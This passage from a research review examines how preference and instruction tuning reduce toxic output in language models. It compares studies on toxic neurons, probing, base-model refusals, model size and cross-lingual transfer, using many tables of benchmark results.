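| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |

The scores come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier study. The toxic neurons accounted for only about a quarter of the effect, even in GPT-2, the model for which Lee and colleagues had proposed their explanation.

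Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how closely its value vector matches the probe's direction. A neuron with an activation of 0.2 and a match of 0.5 contributes 0.1, and halving the activation halves the contribution. A neuron with an activation of −0.2 and a match of −0.5 also contributes 0.1, because the minus signs cancel. Halving its activation to −0.1 reduces toxicity just as much, even though the neuron promotes no toxic words and is barely active.

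There are four possible combinations of signs. The last two columns show how the neurons whose contribution fell after DPO were divided among them.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Activation falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Activation falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
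| Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only neurons in the top row. Yang and colleagues changed all four groups in the base models. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the way the researchers selected the neurons made it likely. The four groups contain more than half of all the feed-forward neurons, and the researchers chose them because their contribution to toxicity fell during DPO. They left out the 42 to 48 per cent of neurons whose contribution rose.

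A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues adjusted the 55 per cent of neurons that matched the toxic direction most closely, lowering activations by 1 per cent in neurons that point towards toxicity and raising them by 1 per cent in those that point away from it. Toxicity fell as far as it did after DPO in Llama, and slightly or much further in the other three models. This shows that many tiny shifts can be enough to lower toxicity, although the edited models were somewhat worse than the DPO models at reproducing the wording of Wikipedia sentences.

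Despite their different numbers, the two studies agree that DPO barely changes the weights, spreads its effect over many neurons and leaves the capacity for toxic text intact. Lee and colleagues thought the small shifts worked by switching off a few toxic neurons later in the network. Yang and colleagues' results indicate that most of the effect comes from the small shifts themselves, at least in larger models.

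Yang and colleagues' method treats toxicity as a single direction, although insults and sexual language may have different ones. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, so those neurons no longer fit the four groups. Both studies used DPO on pairs designed to teach civility. Yang and colleagues expect similar changes in ordinary chat models but did not test any.

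### What tuned models encode about toxicity

*Aligned Probing* does cover ordinary chat models, though it measures something different. Its researchers trained linear probes on the activations in every layer to predict toxicity scores, then correlated the predictions with the actual scores. A high correlation means that the activations contain a good deal of information about toxicity in a form that a simple classifier can read. They did this in four scenarios:

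| Scenario | Activations from | Score to predict | Highest correlation, base models | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt | Prompt's toxicity | 0.83 | Higher |
| Forward | The continuation | Prompt's toxicity | 0.73 | Higher |
| Output | The continuation | Continuation's toxicity | 0.72 | Lower |
| Backward | The prompt | Worst continuation's toxicity | 0.67 | Lower |

While the tuned models generated their less toxic answers, their activations contained more information about the toxicity of the prompt, and less about the toxicity of the answer, than the base models' activations did. The differences were largest in the Forward and Backward scenarios and in the upper layers. The extra information about the prompt fits the behaviour described above, because a model must distinguish abusive prompts from civil ones to treat them differently.

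The figures for continuations may be lower simply because tuned models generate mostly civil text. The toxicity scores of that text vary less, which gives a probe less variation to predict, so the correlation could fall even if the model represented toxicity exactly as before.

Models with more information about the prompt's toxicity also tended to generate less toxic text. In the Forward scenario, the correlation with EMT on toxic prompts was as strong as −0.89. But the comparison mixes base and tuned versions of the same six models. If tuning changes both the activations and the toxicity of the output, this correlation will appear whether or not one causes the other.

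To test for a causal link, the researchers skipped one layer at a time in the base version of OLMo, from layer 2 to layer 10, where information about toxicity is strongest. EMT rose by 2.0 points out of 100 on average, and by 6.2 when they skipped layer 7. They conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity helps a model avoid toxic text. This is possible, but skipping a layer removes everything the layer does, and a damaged model might generate more toxic text for other reasons. The researchers also didn't test a tuned model, so the experiment cannot show that tuning works this way.

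Another comparison suggests that DPO can make more than small adjustments. *Aligned Probing* examined versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that other researchers had trained with DPO specifically to reduce toxicity. EMT on toxic prompts fell from 0.63 to 0.33 for Llama 2 and from 0.63 to 0.29 for Llama 3. The probes also found less information of every kind tested, including the length of the prompt. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct had a similar EMT of 0.38, but instruction tuning generally increased the information about the prompt's toxicity. Two models can therefore reach about the same toxicity score through different internal changes.

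The probes were most accurate in the first third of the layers. *Aligned Probing* presents this as a challenge to Lee and colleagues, whose published examples of toxic neurons were in layers 12 to 19 of 24. The results are compatible if early layers encode how toxic the prompt is and later layers determine which words come next.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, provide some support for this. They looked for several toxic directions at once, which together form a toxic subspace, by calculating which changes in the last layer would most affect the probability of a toxic word. They then removed part of each activation that lay in that subspace:

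h′ = h − βPh

Here h is the activation, P picks out the part of it inside the subspace, and β sets how much of that part to remove. In Mistral 7B, removing toxic directions had little effect in early and middle layers and the most effect in the last.

Singh and colleagues tested a way to reduce toxicity in models that happened to include Mistral 7B and an instruction-tuned version of it. The average toxicity score was 50.4 out of 100 for the base model and 39.3 for the tuned one. Removing the toxic subspace cut these scores by 38 and 34 per cent, to 31.4 and 25.9. The tuned model therefore still had toxic directions that affected its output, and removing them reduced toxicity by nearly the same proportion as in the base model. The study does not compare the two subspaces, so they may differ.

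The method had almost no effect on GPT-2 medium, whose score fell from 54.3 to 53.9. Lee and colleagues had nearly halved GPT-2's toxicity by subtracting a single direction, so the method probably failed because of how Singh and colleagues searched for the subspace. Which "toxic directions" researchers find in a model depends partly on their search method.

### Refusals before tuning

If tuning leaves the capacity for toxic text in place, it might also build on a capacity for civility that the base model already had. The clearest evidence is about refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a safety test, to base and chat models from three families: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B. The Llama 1 chat model was Vicuna, which other researchers had made from Llama 1.

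The base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for the chat models. Both groups refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

Kissane and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals that are worded differently, which are probably more common in base models, and it would also count an answer that apologised and then complied as a refusal. The researchers also read some of the answers as a check.

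The prompt format matters more. The base models received each request with labels for a user and an assistant, which makes a polite refusal a more natural continuation than after a bare request. In a follow-up test reported in the discussion under the post, Pythia 12B, a base model with public training data, refused 13 per cent of requests. With an added introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100 per cent, although in many cases it did so by claiming not to understand the request.

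Kissane and colleagues looked for a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction to the base model made the base model refuse more harmful requests, and removing the direction almost eliminated refusals. This suggests that tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

Llama 1 did not fit this account as well. Its base version refused about half of the requests, usually in short, blunt sentences, whereas Vicuna, the tuned version, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still increased refusals, but removing it from the base model did not stop them. Tuning may therefore have given Llama 1 a partly new way of refusing.

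The difference may come from the pretraining data. Qwen and Gemma were both developed after ChatGPT's release, so their data could include chatbot refusals. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's data, and that Qwen's developers had trained the next version on synthetic text and instruction examples. These models may have been weakly tuned before their official tuning began. Llama 1's web data all predates ChatGPT, so copied chatbot answers can't explain every refusal by a base model. But Llama 1 was also less capable than Gemma, and one older model isn't enough to separate these explanations.

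A base model that can refuse, such as Llama 1 7B, can still generate abuse. In Wang and colleagues' test, which did not involve an assistant, it usually continued ToxiGen's hateful statements with toxic text. An experiment could connect the two results by adding the refusal direction to base models while they continue such statements, then measuring how toxic the continuations are and how many are refusals.

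## Does the effect of tuning depend on model size?

Most of the pairs compared so far have 1 to 13 billion parameters, but the largest language models have hundreds of billions. If tuning worked much better or worse in larger models, these pairs would be a poor guide to the products most people use. In existing tests, the effect of tuning does not vary consistently with size above about 1 billion parameters, and the choice of tuning data usually matters far more.

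The drop in toxicity depends on how toxic the base model was and how much of that toxicity the tuning removes, and model size could affect either.

### Base models of different sizes

The Pythia models are useful for studying the effect of size because their developers trained all eight on the same text with the same settings. Jain and colleagues gave each model 5,000 English prompts.

| Parameters | AT | EP |
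|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.21 | 37.5% |
| 160 million | 0.25 | 43.0% |
| 410 million | 0.30 | 46.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.31 | 48.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.32 | 48.5% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.32 | 48.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.33 | 49.7% |
| 12 billion | 0.33 | 49.3% |

Average toxicity rose by more than half between the smallest model and the largest, but about 85 per cent of the rise occurred below 1 billion parameters, and toxicity levelled off near 2.8 billion. Cohen's d is at least 0.3 between the 70-million-parameter model and those with at least 1 billion parameters, but at most 0.1 between the 2.8-billion and 12-billion models.

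Jain and colleagues think that toxic language is a rare kind of text that only large enough models learn, much as larger models memorise more of their training data. Another possible reason is that very small models fail to use all of a prompt several hundred tokens long. Many of the prompts in this test are hostile, so a model that matches their tone more closely will have higher average toxicity. Separate results for mild and toxic prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because better tone-matching should raise toxicity mainly after toxic prompts.

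Across all the base models in the study, not just Pythia, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015. It was still statistically significant (p < 0.001). Squaring 0.015 gives about 0.0002, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for 0.02 per cent of the variation in scores. The p-value measures something else, namely how surprising such a correlation would be if the true one were zero. With n independent scores, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, so the test statistic is roughly:

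z = r√n

A correlation of 0.015 reaches a p-value below 0.001 (z of at least 3.29) with about 48,000 scores, and a single model tested in a single language produced 50,000 continuations. With that much data, almost any nonzero correlation will be significant. The calculation also treats every score as independent, although the study included only about 16 base models and so had few separate observations of model size.

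A correlation this small does not contradict the Pythia results. Scores vary widely within each model, and a straight line fits the Pythia curve badly because the curve is steep at first and then flat. Even within Pythia, the published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.09. Adding models from other families, which were trained on different text, hides the pattern further.

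In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), mostly from the chip company NVIDIA, tested a much wider range of sizes. Their five base models had 126 million to 530 billion parameters and were all trained on the same English text. They used the full RealToxicityPrompts set, with 25 continuations per prompt. EMT was 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.57 for the other four. EP rose only from 57 to 59 per cent across a roughly 4,000-fold increase in size.

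Human raters found the same flat pattern. For each of 300 prompts, five people judged each model's most toxic continuation.

Wang, Ping and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the training data rather than from model size. Their results support the claim that it does not come from model size, but all five models had the same training data, so the experiment could not measure the effect of changing that data.

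Both studies found little change above 1 billion parameters. They differ about smaller models, possibly because the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are so short. A 126-million-parameter model may be about as good as a large one at following the tone of a dozen tokens, but worse at following the tone of several paragraphs.

### Are larger models harder to detoxify?

Wang, Ping and colleagues also tried to make their five models less toxic. In one method, they trained each model further on web documents that Perspective had rated among the least toxic 2 per cent. In the other, they trained each model on the less toxic half of the documents it had generated itself. The second method worked better at every size, but both were less effective on larger models.

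| Parameters | EP, before | EP, after clean web text | EP, after filtered self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% |

Training on self-generated text lowered EP by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and by 16 in the largest. Each model trained on its own text, so differences in that text could explain part of the gap. But training on clean web text also lowered EP less in the largest model, by 10 points compared with 20 in the smallest.

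The researchers suggest that a large model needs more training to unlearn toxic text. Doubling the number of self-generated documents for the 530-billion-parameter model lowered its EP from 43 to 41 per cent, and increasing the number of passes through the original documents from three to five lowered it to 39 per cent. However, the extra passes made the model worse than the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model both at predicting ordinary text and on a set of nine language tasks.

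Too little training is probably not the whole explanation. After three passes through the clean web text, the 530-billion-parameter model had lost much more of its ability to predict ordinary text than the smallest model had. The training therefore changed the large model considerably without removing much of its toxicity.

This is one of the closest available tests of whether model size changes the effect of further training, because the researchers used the same methods at five sizes. But the training included no requests, refusals or preference judgements, and the models still learned only to continue documents. The result may therefore not apply to a chat model that learns to answer in a different voice.

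An older experiment at Anthropic gave the opposite result. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before each user's message, they put the same text of about 4,600 words, which contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful assistant. None of them showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

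The researchers then trained the models to behave as though this text were present even when it was not, a method they call context distillation. Let C be the fixed text and X the text that follows. The training minimises:

KL( P₀(X | C) ‖ P(X) )

P₀(X | C) is the probability that the original model assigns to X after reading C, and P(X) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to X without C. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

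Askell and colleagues found that the benefits of simple measures such as prompting and distillation generally grew with model size. In their toxicity test, larger untreated models were more toxic than smaller ones, but prompting and distillation both reduced toxicity more in the larger models.

Wang, Ping and colleagues trained their models to favor clean documents over the pretraining mixture, whereas Askell and colleagues used a prompt that relied on what each model had already learned about how a polite assistant writes. Larger models may have learned this better and may follow a long prompt more reliably. Small models often did worse on ordinary tasks with the prompt than without it, which Askell and colleagues attribute to confusion. Ordinary instruction tuning resembles the prompting experiment in that it teaches a model to write as an assistant, so its effect need not shrink with size,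 even though the effect of training on clean documents does.

### Tuned models from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Jain and colleagues tested two families of tuned models, Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2, at three sizes each. The figures below combine the results for German, English, Spanish, French and Italian prompts.

| Parameters | Llama 2-Chat, AT | Llama 2-Chat, EP | Tulu 2 after DPO, AT | Tulu 2 after DPO, EP |
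|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.095 | 0.8% | 0.101 | 10.1% |
| 13 billion | 0.078 | 0.6% | 0.110 | 13.9% |
| 70 billion | 0.088 | 0.9% | 0.108 | 9.9% |

As model size increased, average toxicity fell and then rose in Llama 2-Chat, and did the reverse in Tulu 2. The changes are small. Every comparison involving a 70-billion-parameter model has a Cohen's d below 0.15, and the biggest gap in the table, between the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models, has a d of about 0.26. At every size, the choice of family affected EP much more than the number of parameters did.

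Two other tuned families in the same study show no common trend either. In the Swallow models, which Jain and colleagues tested in Japanese, average toxicity fell slightly from 0.159 at 7 billion parameters to 0.145 at 70 billion. In the bloomz models, it rose from 0.142 at 560 million to 0.182 at 7.1 billion for the languages with the most available text, although the smallest model's unusually short answers probably lowered its score.

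Jain and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the irregular results. Developers may choose training settings less carefully for small models, or train the reward model on answers from larger models. Small models may also unlearn harmful behaviour less easily, though Wang, Ping and colleagues found the opposite.

The study did not include the 70-billion-parameter base model, so these results show how toxic the tuned models are, but not how much tuning changed the largest ones. At the two smaller sizes, tuning reduced toxicity by between 64 and 74 per cent in both families. Meta's own test included both the base and tuned 70-billion-parameter models, but every size of Llama 2-Chat scored almost zero, so the test cannot show whether tuning works better at some sizes than at others.

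*How Far Can Camels Go?* provides a more direct comparison, because it tuned Llama 1 on each of twelve instruction datasets at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tuned 13-billion model was less toxic than the tuned 7-billion model for eight datasets and more toxic for four. On average, tuning lowered the toxicity rate by 27 percentage points in the smaller model and 32 in the larger one. The eight-to-four split could easily be chance, and the results for single datasets varied much more than the average.

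One older result comes from a much larger pair. Wang, Ping and colleagues report that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model tuned with RLHF, produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when it was instructed to be respectful. Many of the newer, smaller pairs showed a larger reduction, but the tuning data and the test also differed, so the gap may have nothing to do with size.

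### Answers to risky requests

M-ALERT, a safety test, provides paired results for newer models across a wider range of sizes. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) built it by machine-translating about 15,000 English prompts from an existing test into German, Spanish, French and Italian. The prompts cover 32 categories of risk, including theft, weapons, drugs, suicide and hatred of various groups. About 40 models generated answers of up to 200 tokens, and Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

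The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over categories and languages, for the model families tested at more than one size.

| Model | Unsafe, base | Unsafe, tuned | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.5% | 1.3% | 30.3 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.4% | 1.0% | 30.4 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28.7% | 1.0% | 27.7 | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.2% | 4.1% | 38.1 | 90% |
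| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 2.6% | 33.8 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.2% | 12.5% | 26.7 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.5% | 4.2% | 35.3 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.4% | 2.2% | 30.3 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 2.4% | 21.8 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9% | 1.3% | 11.6 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.0% | 1.7% | 10.3 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.5% | 1.7% | 19.8 | 92% |

Friedrich and colleagues report that base models tend to become safer as they grow and that the trend is weaker for tuned models. They are cautious about this, and also write that there is no clear trend between size and safety overall. Most of the evidence for a trend in base models comes from Qwen2.5, where the share of unsafe answers fell from about 39 per cent in the smallest model to 12 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model, then rose again at 72 billion. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed with size in Gemma 2.

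In Qwen2.5, tuning removed between 86 and 93 per cent of the unsafe answers at every size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only 68 per cent at 0.5 billion. The effect seems much smaller in the larger models when measured in percentage points, because their base versions gave fewer unsafe answers to begin with.

Differences between tuned models of similar size were at least as large. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of parameters and come from the same company, but their tuned versions gave unsafe answers 3.3 and 1.3 per cent of the time. The ratio between the tuned 1.5-billion- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models was about the same. Aya-23-8B, a tuned multilingual model from Cohere, gave unsafe answers about a third of the time.

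The smallest differences in the table may reflect mistakes by the judge, Llama Guard. When the researchers checked a sample of its decisions against human labels, it had an F1 score of 84 per cent and occasionally missed unsafe answers. So few unsafe answers remain after tuning that missing a few more for one model than for another could change the models' order. The test also counts refusals as safe answers.

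### Why the two tests disagree about base models

Pythia's continuations became more toxic with size, while the answers of the Qwen2.5 base models mostly became safer. These results are compatible because the tests measure different behaviour. A larger base model is better at continuing a hostile web page in the same tone. M-ALERT's prompts are mostly questions and instructions, such as one asking how to claim a tax deduction without qualifying for it, and most of its categories concern crime, drugs or weapons rather than abusive language. A larger model may have learned more about how careful writers respond to such prompts.

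Larger base models also answered some of M-ALERT's hate prompts more safely, so subject matter alone does not explain the disagreement. On English prompts about ethnic groups, the base version of Llama 3.2 answered unsafely 45 per cent of the time at 1 billion parameters and 41 per cent at 3 billion. On prompts about women, the rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent.

The age of the models may also matter. Pythia's training text predates ChatGPT, while that of newer base models may include chatbot answers. If larger models learn more from these answers, they could respond to risky requests more safely even before their developers tune them. Giving M-ALERT's prompts to Pythia would help to test this. If its answers also became safer with size, chatbot text would not be needed to explain the trend.

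### A clean test of the effect of size

A clean test would start with base models of several sizes, all trained on the same text, and tune each of them on the same requests and preference judgements. The researchers would give every base and tuned model the same prompts. Let b and t be the toxicity rates before and after tuning, with S for a small model and L for a large one. They could then compare the effect of tuning in two ways:

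Difference in points = (b_L − t_L) − (b_S − t_S)

Ratio of remaining toxicity = (t_L / b_L) / (t_S / b_S)

A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 would mean that model size did not change the effect of tuning on that scale. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, as they do for Qwen2.5. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the absolute fall in unsafe answers shrank by 25 percentage points, but the relative fall changed only from 89 to 86 per cent. Researchers should therefore report both measures and choose the main one before seeing the results.

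"The same recipe" also needs a definition, because identical training settings may suit one size better than another, as the damage to the 530-billion-parameter model shows. It would be fairer to search for good settings in the same way at every size and repeat each training run from several random starting points. The test also needs many prompts, because tuned models produce so little toxic text. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between toxicity rates of 2 and 3 per cent requires about 3,800 prompts per model.

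Some of the materials already exist, including the two sizes of Apertus 1.5. Friedrich and colleagues have also released the models' answers from M-ALERT. Without rerunning the models, anyone could score those answers with a toxicity classifier and see whether the pattern across seven sizes of Qwen2.5 holds for abusive language as well as for unsafe answers.

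## Does the effect of tuning carry over to other languages?

Tuning usually makes models less toxic in other languages too, even though most models learn mainly from English text. The reduction tends to be smaller in languages with less text available, and in a few models it disappears. Two studies found that preference tuning on English examples alone lowers toxicity in other languages, although it can make a model less fluent or more likely to answer in the wrong language.

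### The same pairs in different languages

Jain and colleagues grouped the 17 languages in their test by how much text and other data exist for each. Their labels, high-, medium- and low-resource, only compare these languages with one another, since all 17 are fairly well supported by world standards.

Their results include both base and tuned versions for the first two groups. The high-resource figures below combine German, English, Spanish and French. The medium-resource figures cover only Italian, except those for StableLM 2, which also cover Dutch and Portuguese. The Tulu 2 models are the versions after DPO.

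| Base model → tuned version | AT, high-resource | Change | AT, medium-resource | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.271 → 0.093 | −66% | 0.256 → 0.101 | −61% |
| Llama 2 13B → Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.298 → 0.076 | −74% | 0.286 → 0.085 | −70% |
| Llama 2 7B → Tulu 2 7B | 0.271 → 0.096 | −65% | 0.256 → 0.122 | −52% |
| Llama 2 13B → Tulu 2 13B | 0.298 → 0.108 | −64% | 0.286 → 0.120 | −58% |
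| StableLM 2 1.6B → StableLM 2 Zephyr | 0.303 → 0.173 | −43% | 0.269 → 0.171 | −36% |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct (v0.1) | 0.273 → 0.184 | −33% | 0.237 → 0.197 | −17% |
| Mistral 7B → Zephyr 7B beta | 0.273 → 0.220 | −19% | 0.237 → 0.251 | +6% |

All seven pairs improved less in the medium-resource languages, though they are not independent tests because they share four base models. The gap in improvement is small for Llama 2-Chat but 16 percentage points for Mistral 7B Instruct. Zephyr 7B was slightly more toxic on average in Italian than its base model, although its EP in Italian fell from 41.0 to 35.2 per cent.

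Every base model was less toxic in the medium-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, but the reverse was true for six of the seven tuned models. The table may understate how much better tuning works in English, because English prompts make up only a quarter of the high-resource group.

Jain and colleagues tested two more pairs of models, each in one language. They gave Japanese prompts to Swallow 7B and its instruction-tuned version. They gave Hindi prompts to the Hindi base model OpenHathi and to Airavata, an instruction-tuned model built on it.

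| Pair | AT | EMT | EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 7B → Instruct (Japanese) | 0.311 → 0.159 | 0.48 → 0.43 | 52.0% → 45.4% |
| OpenHathi 7B → Airavata (Hindi) | 0.328 → 0.186 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 46.0% → 36.4% |

Average toxicity fell by 49 per cent in Japanese and 43 per cent in Hindi, so the effect is not limited to European languages. But EP, the share of prompts that led to something toxic at least once in ten tries, fell by only 13 and 21 per cent and remained high for both tuned models. Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, almost never produced a clearly toxic continuation in either group of languages.

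The low-resource group contains no base models, so these results can't show how much tuning helps there.

### Why some languages look more toxic than others

Jain and colleagues also gave prompts in all 17 languages to three families of multilingual tuned models. The models were least toxic on average in Russian and Dutch, and highly toxic in Hindi and Czech.

| Model | AT, high-resource | AT, medium | AT, low | EP, high-resource | EP, medium | EP, low |
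|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 26.4% | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| Aya101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 34.0% | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| bloomz 7.1B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 34.2% | 28.9% | 41.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity falls as more language resources become available. They suggest that Hindi does badly because models see little Hindi in pretraining and receive no safety training in it. The table only modestly supports the overall trend. All three models had their highest average toxicity in the low-resource group, but the difference from the high-resource group is small (Cohen's d between about 0.1 and 0.2), and bloomz was least toxic in the medium group. Resource level also can't explain the extremes, because Hindi is in the same group as Russian and Dutch.

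The models copied the tone of the prompt more closely in Czech, Hindi and English, where the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and the continuation was about 0.60, than in Russian and Chinese, where it was only 0.36. Closer copying would make a model more toxic on a test with many hostile prompts. Jain and colleagues suggest that models match the tone in English because they follow instructions well, and in Czech and Hindi because they follow instructions badly and behave more like base models. Since a high correlation could then come from either good or bad instruction-following, the correlations alone are weak evidence for either explanation.

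The prompts may also contribute to the ranking, because they came from different web pages in each language. In nine languages, an average of nearly a third of the prompts are machine translations of toxic documents. But translation does not clearly explain the ranking, because each end has one language with translated prompts (Czech or Dutch) and one without (Hindi or Russian). Perspective is also biased against some languages, such as German, which makes the comparison even less certain.

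### The same prompts in every language

One way to avoid this problem is to use the same prompts in every language. For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) had professional translators adapt 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to make a set in 28 languages. Half of the prompts were openly toxic, and the rest were milder openings of sentences that ended in toxic text.

The translators also saw the end of each sentence so that they could preserve its intent. They could replace American references with local ones. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington could become Toussaint Louverture.

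For most languages, the team added 50 to 100 prompts about sensitive local subjects. The prompts had to be hard to translate into English, potentially offensive to a native speaker, and free of openly toxic words, which a simple word list could catch. In Thailand, where criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences, even a question about the role of a monarch could lead to an offensive answer.

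The two teams criticise each other's methods. Jain and colleagues argue that translated prompts can miss cultural nuance or change how toxic a sentence is, and that tests built from them underestimate toxicity. de Wynter and colleagues argue that scraping and machine translation don't draw on native speakers' knowledge, especially of local expressions and subtle insults. When Jain and colleagues gave both sets of prompts to multilingual models, the models' output was more toxic on average with Jain and colleagues' prompts. But those prompts are much longer, so the result doesn't show that natural prompts elicit more toxic text than translated ones.

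The choice of prompts could change how languages rank. If the prompts come from local web pages, a high score may reflect what people write on those pages. If the prompts are translated, an English insult may sound odd in Korean, and a model may be less likely to continue it in the same tone, so translation could hide a real rise in toxicity outside English. Comparing a base model with its tuned version in the same language is much more reliable, because both receive identical prompts.

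*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) used RTP-LX to test both versions of five models from 2024. For each prompt, the models generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which were scored with Perspective. The toxicity figures below are averages over 16 languages other than English. The last column shows how often a model's continuations of neutral sentences stayed entirely in the original language.

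| Model | EMT, base → instruct | Change | Text in the right language, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.555 → 0.398 | −28% | 83% → 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.597 → 0.481 | −19% | 81% → 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.579 → 0.488 | −16% | 59% → 15% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.483 → 0.471 | −2% | 18% → 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.517 → 0.539 | +4% | 40% → 81% |

Four of the five models became less toxic after tuning, though Mistral hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 became slightly more toxic. The Llama 3.1 result is surprising because Meta trained Llama 3.1 Instruct to follow instructions in eight languages, while Llama 3 was trained mainly on English.

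The scoring method may explain part of this result. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the language of the prompt, and EMT rises with the number of continuations scored. If the shares in the last column also held for toxic prompts, about 10 of the 25 continuations from the base version of Llama 3.1 would have counted, compared with about 20 from the instruct version. If each continuation from either version had a 5 per cent chance of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation would be 40 per cent for the base version and 64 per cent for the instruct version. The opposite may have happened with Llama 3, whose instruct version usually switched to another language and so had fewer continuations to score.

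This is only a possible explanation, because the language shares come from longer continuations of harmless sentences. For Llama 3.1 Instruct, counting continuations in every language made little difference to EMT (0.551 instead of 0.539), but the base model might be more affected. Gemma 2 9B gives the cleanest comparison, since both versions stayed in the right language about equally often. Its EMT fell by 19 per cent, or by 17 per cent if a second published figure for the instruct version, 0.495, is correct.

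### Preference tuning in English only

These comparisons don't show whether English tuning data is enough, because developers may also have used data in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested this directly in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They are a different team from the one that trained Olmo-1B on 4chan posts.

They trained six models with DPO on the English pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for GPT-2, then tested each model on RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt. Five were base models. The sixth, Aya-23, had already received multilingual instruction tuning, so its results show the effect of English DPO on a model that is already tuned.

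| Model | AT | EMT | EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.121 → 0.028 | 0.502 → 0.157 | 46.8% → 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 0.122 → 0.033 | 0.493 → 0.185 | 45.6% → 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.139 → 0.054 | 0.517 → 0.269 | 49.2% → 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.142 → 0.061 | 0.557 → 0.314 | 55.5% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 → 0.063 | 0.613 → 0.298 | 64.2% → 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 0.150 → 0.062 | 0.559 → 0.303 | 56.8% → 23.2% |

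All six models became much less toxic. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from nearly half to about one in 25. English is only one of the 17 languages, so it cannot explain a drop this large on its own. The improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

The larger models improved less. EP fell by 92 per cent in mGPT and 86 per cent in BLOOM 1.7B, but by only 59 to 71 per cent in the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues think the training method is the main reason. They trained every parameter of the two small models, but used QLoRA for the larger ones. QLoRA keeps a compressed copy of the model fixed and trains a small set of added weights, here less than 2 per cent of the total. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B with QLoRA for the same number of steps, it remained more toxic than the version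 in which every parameter was trained.

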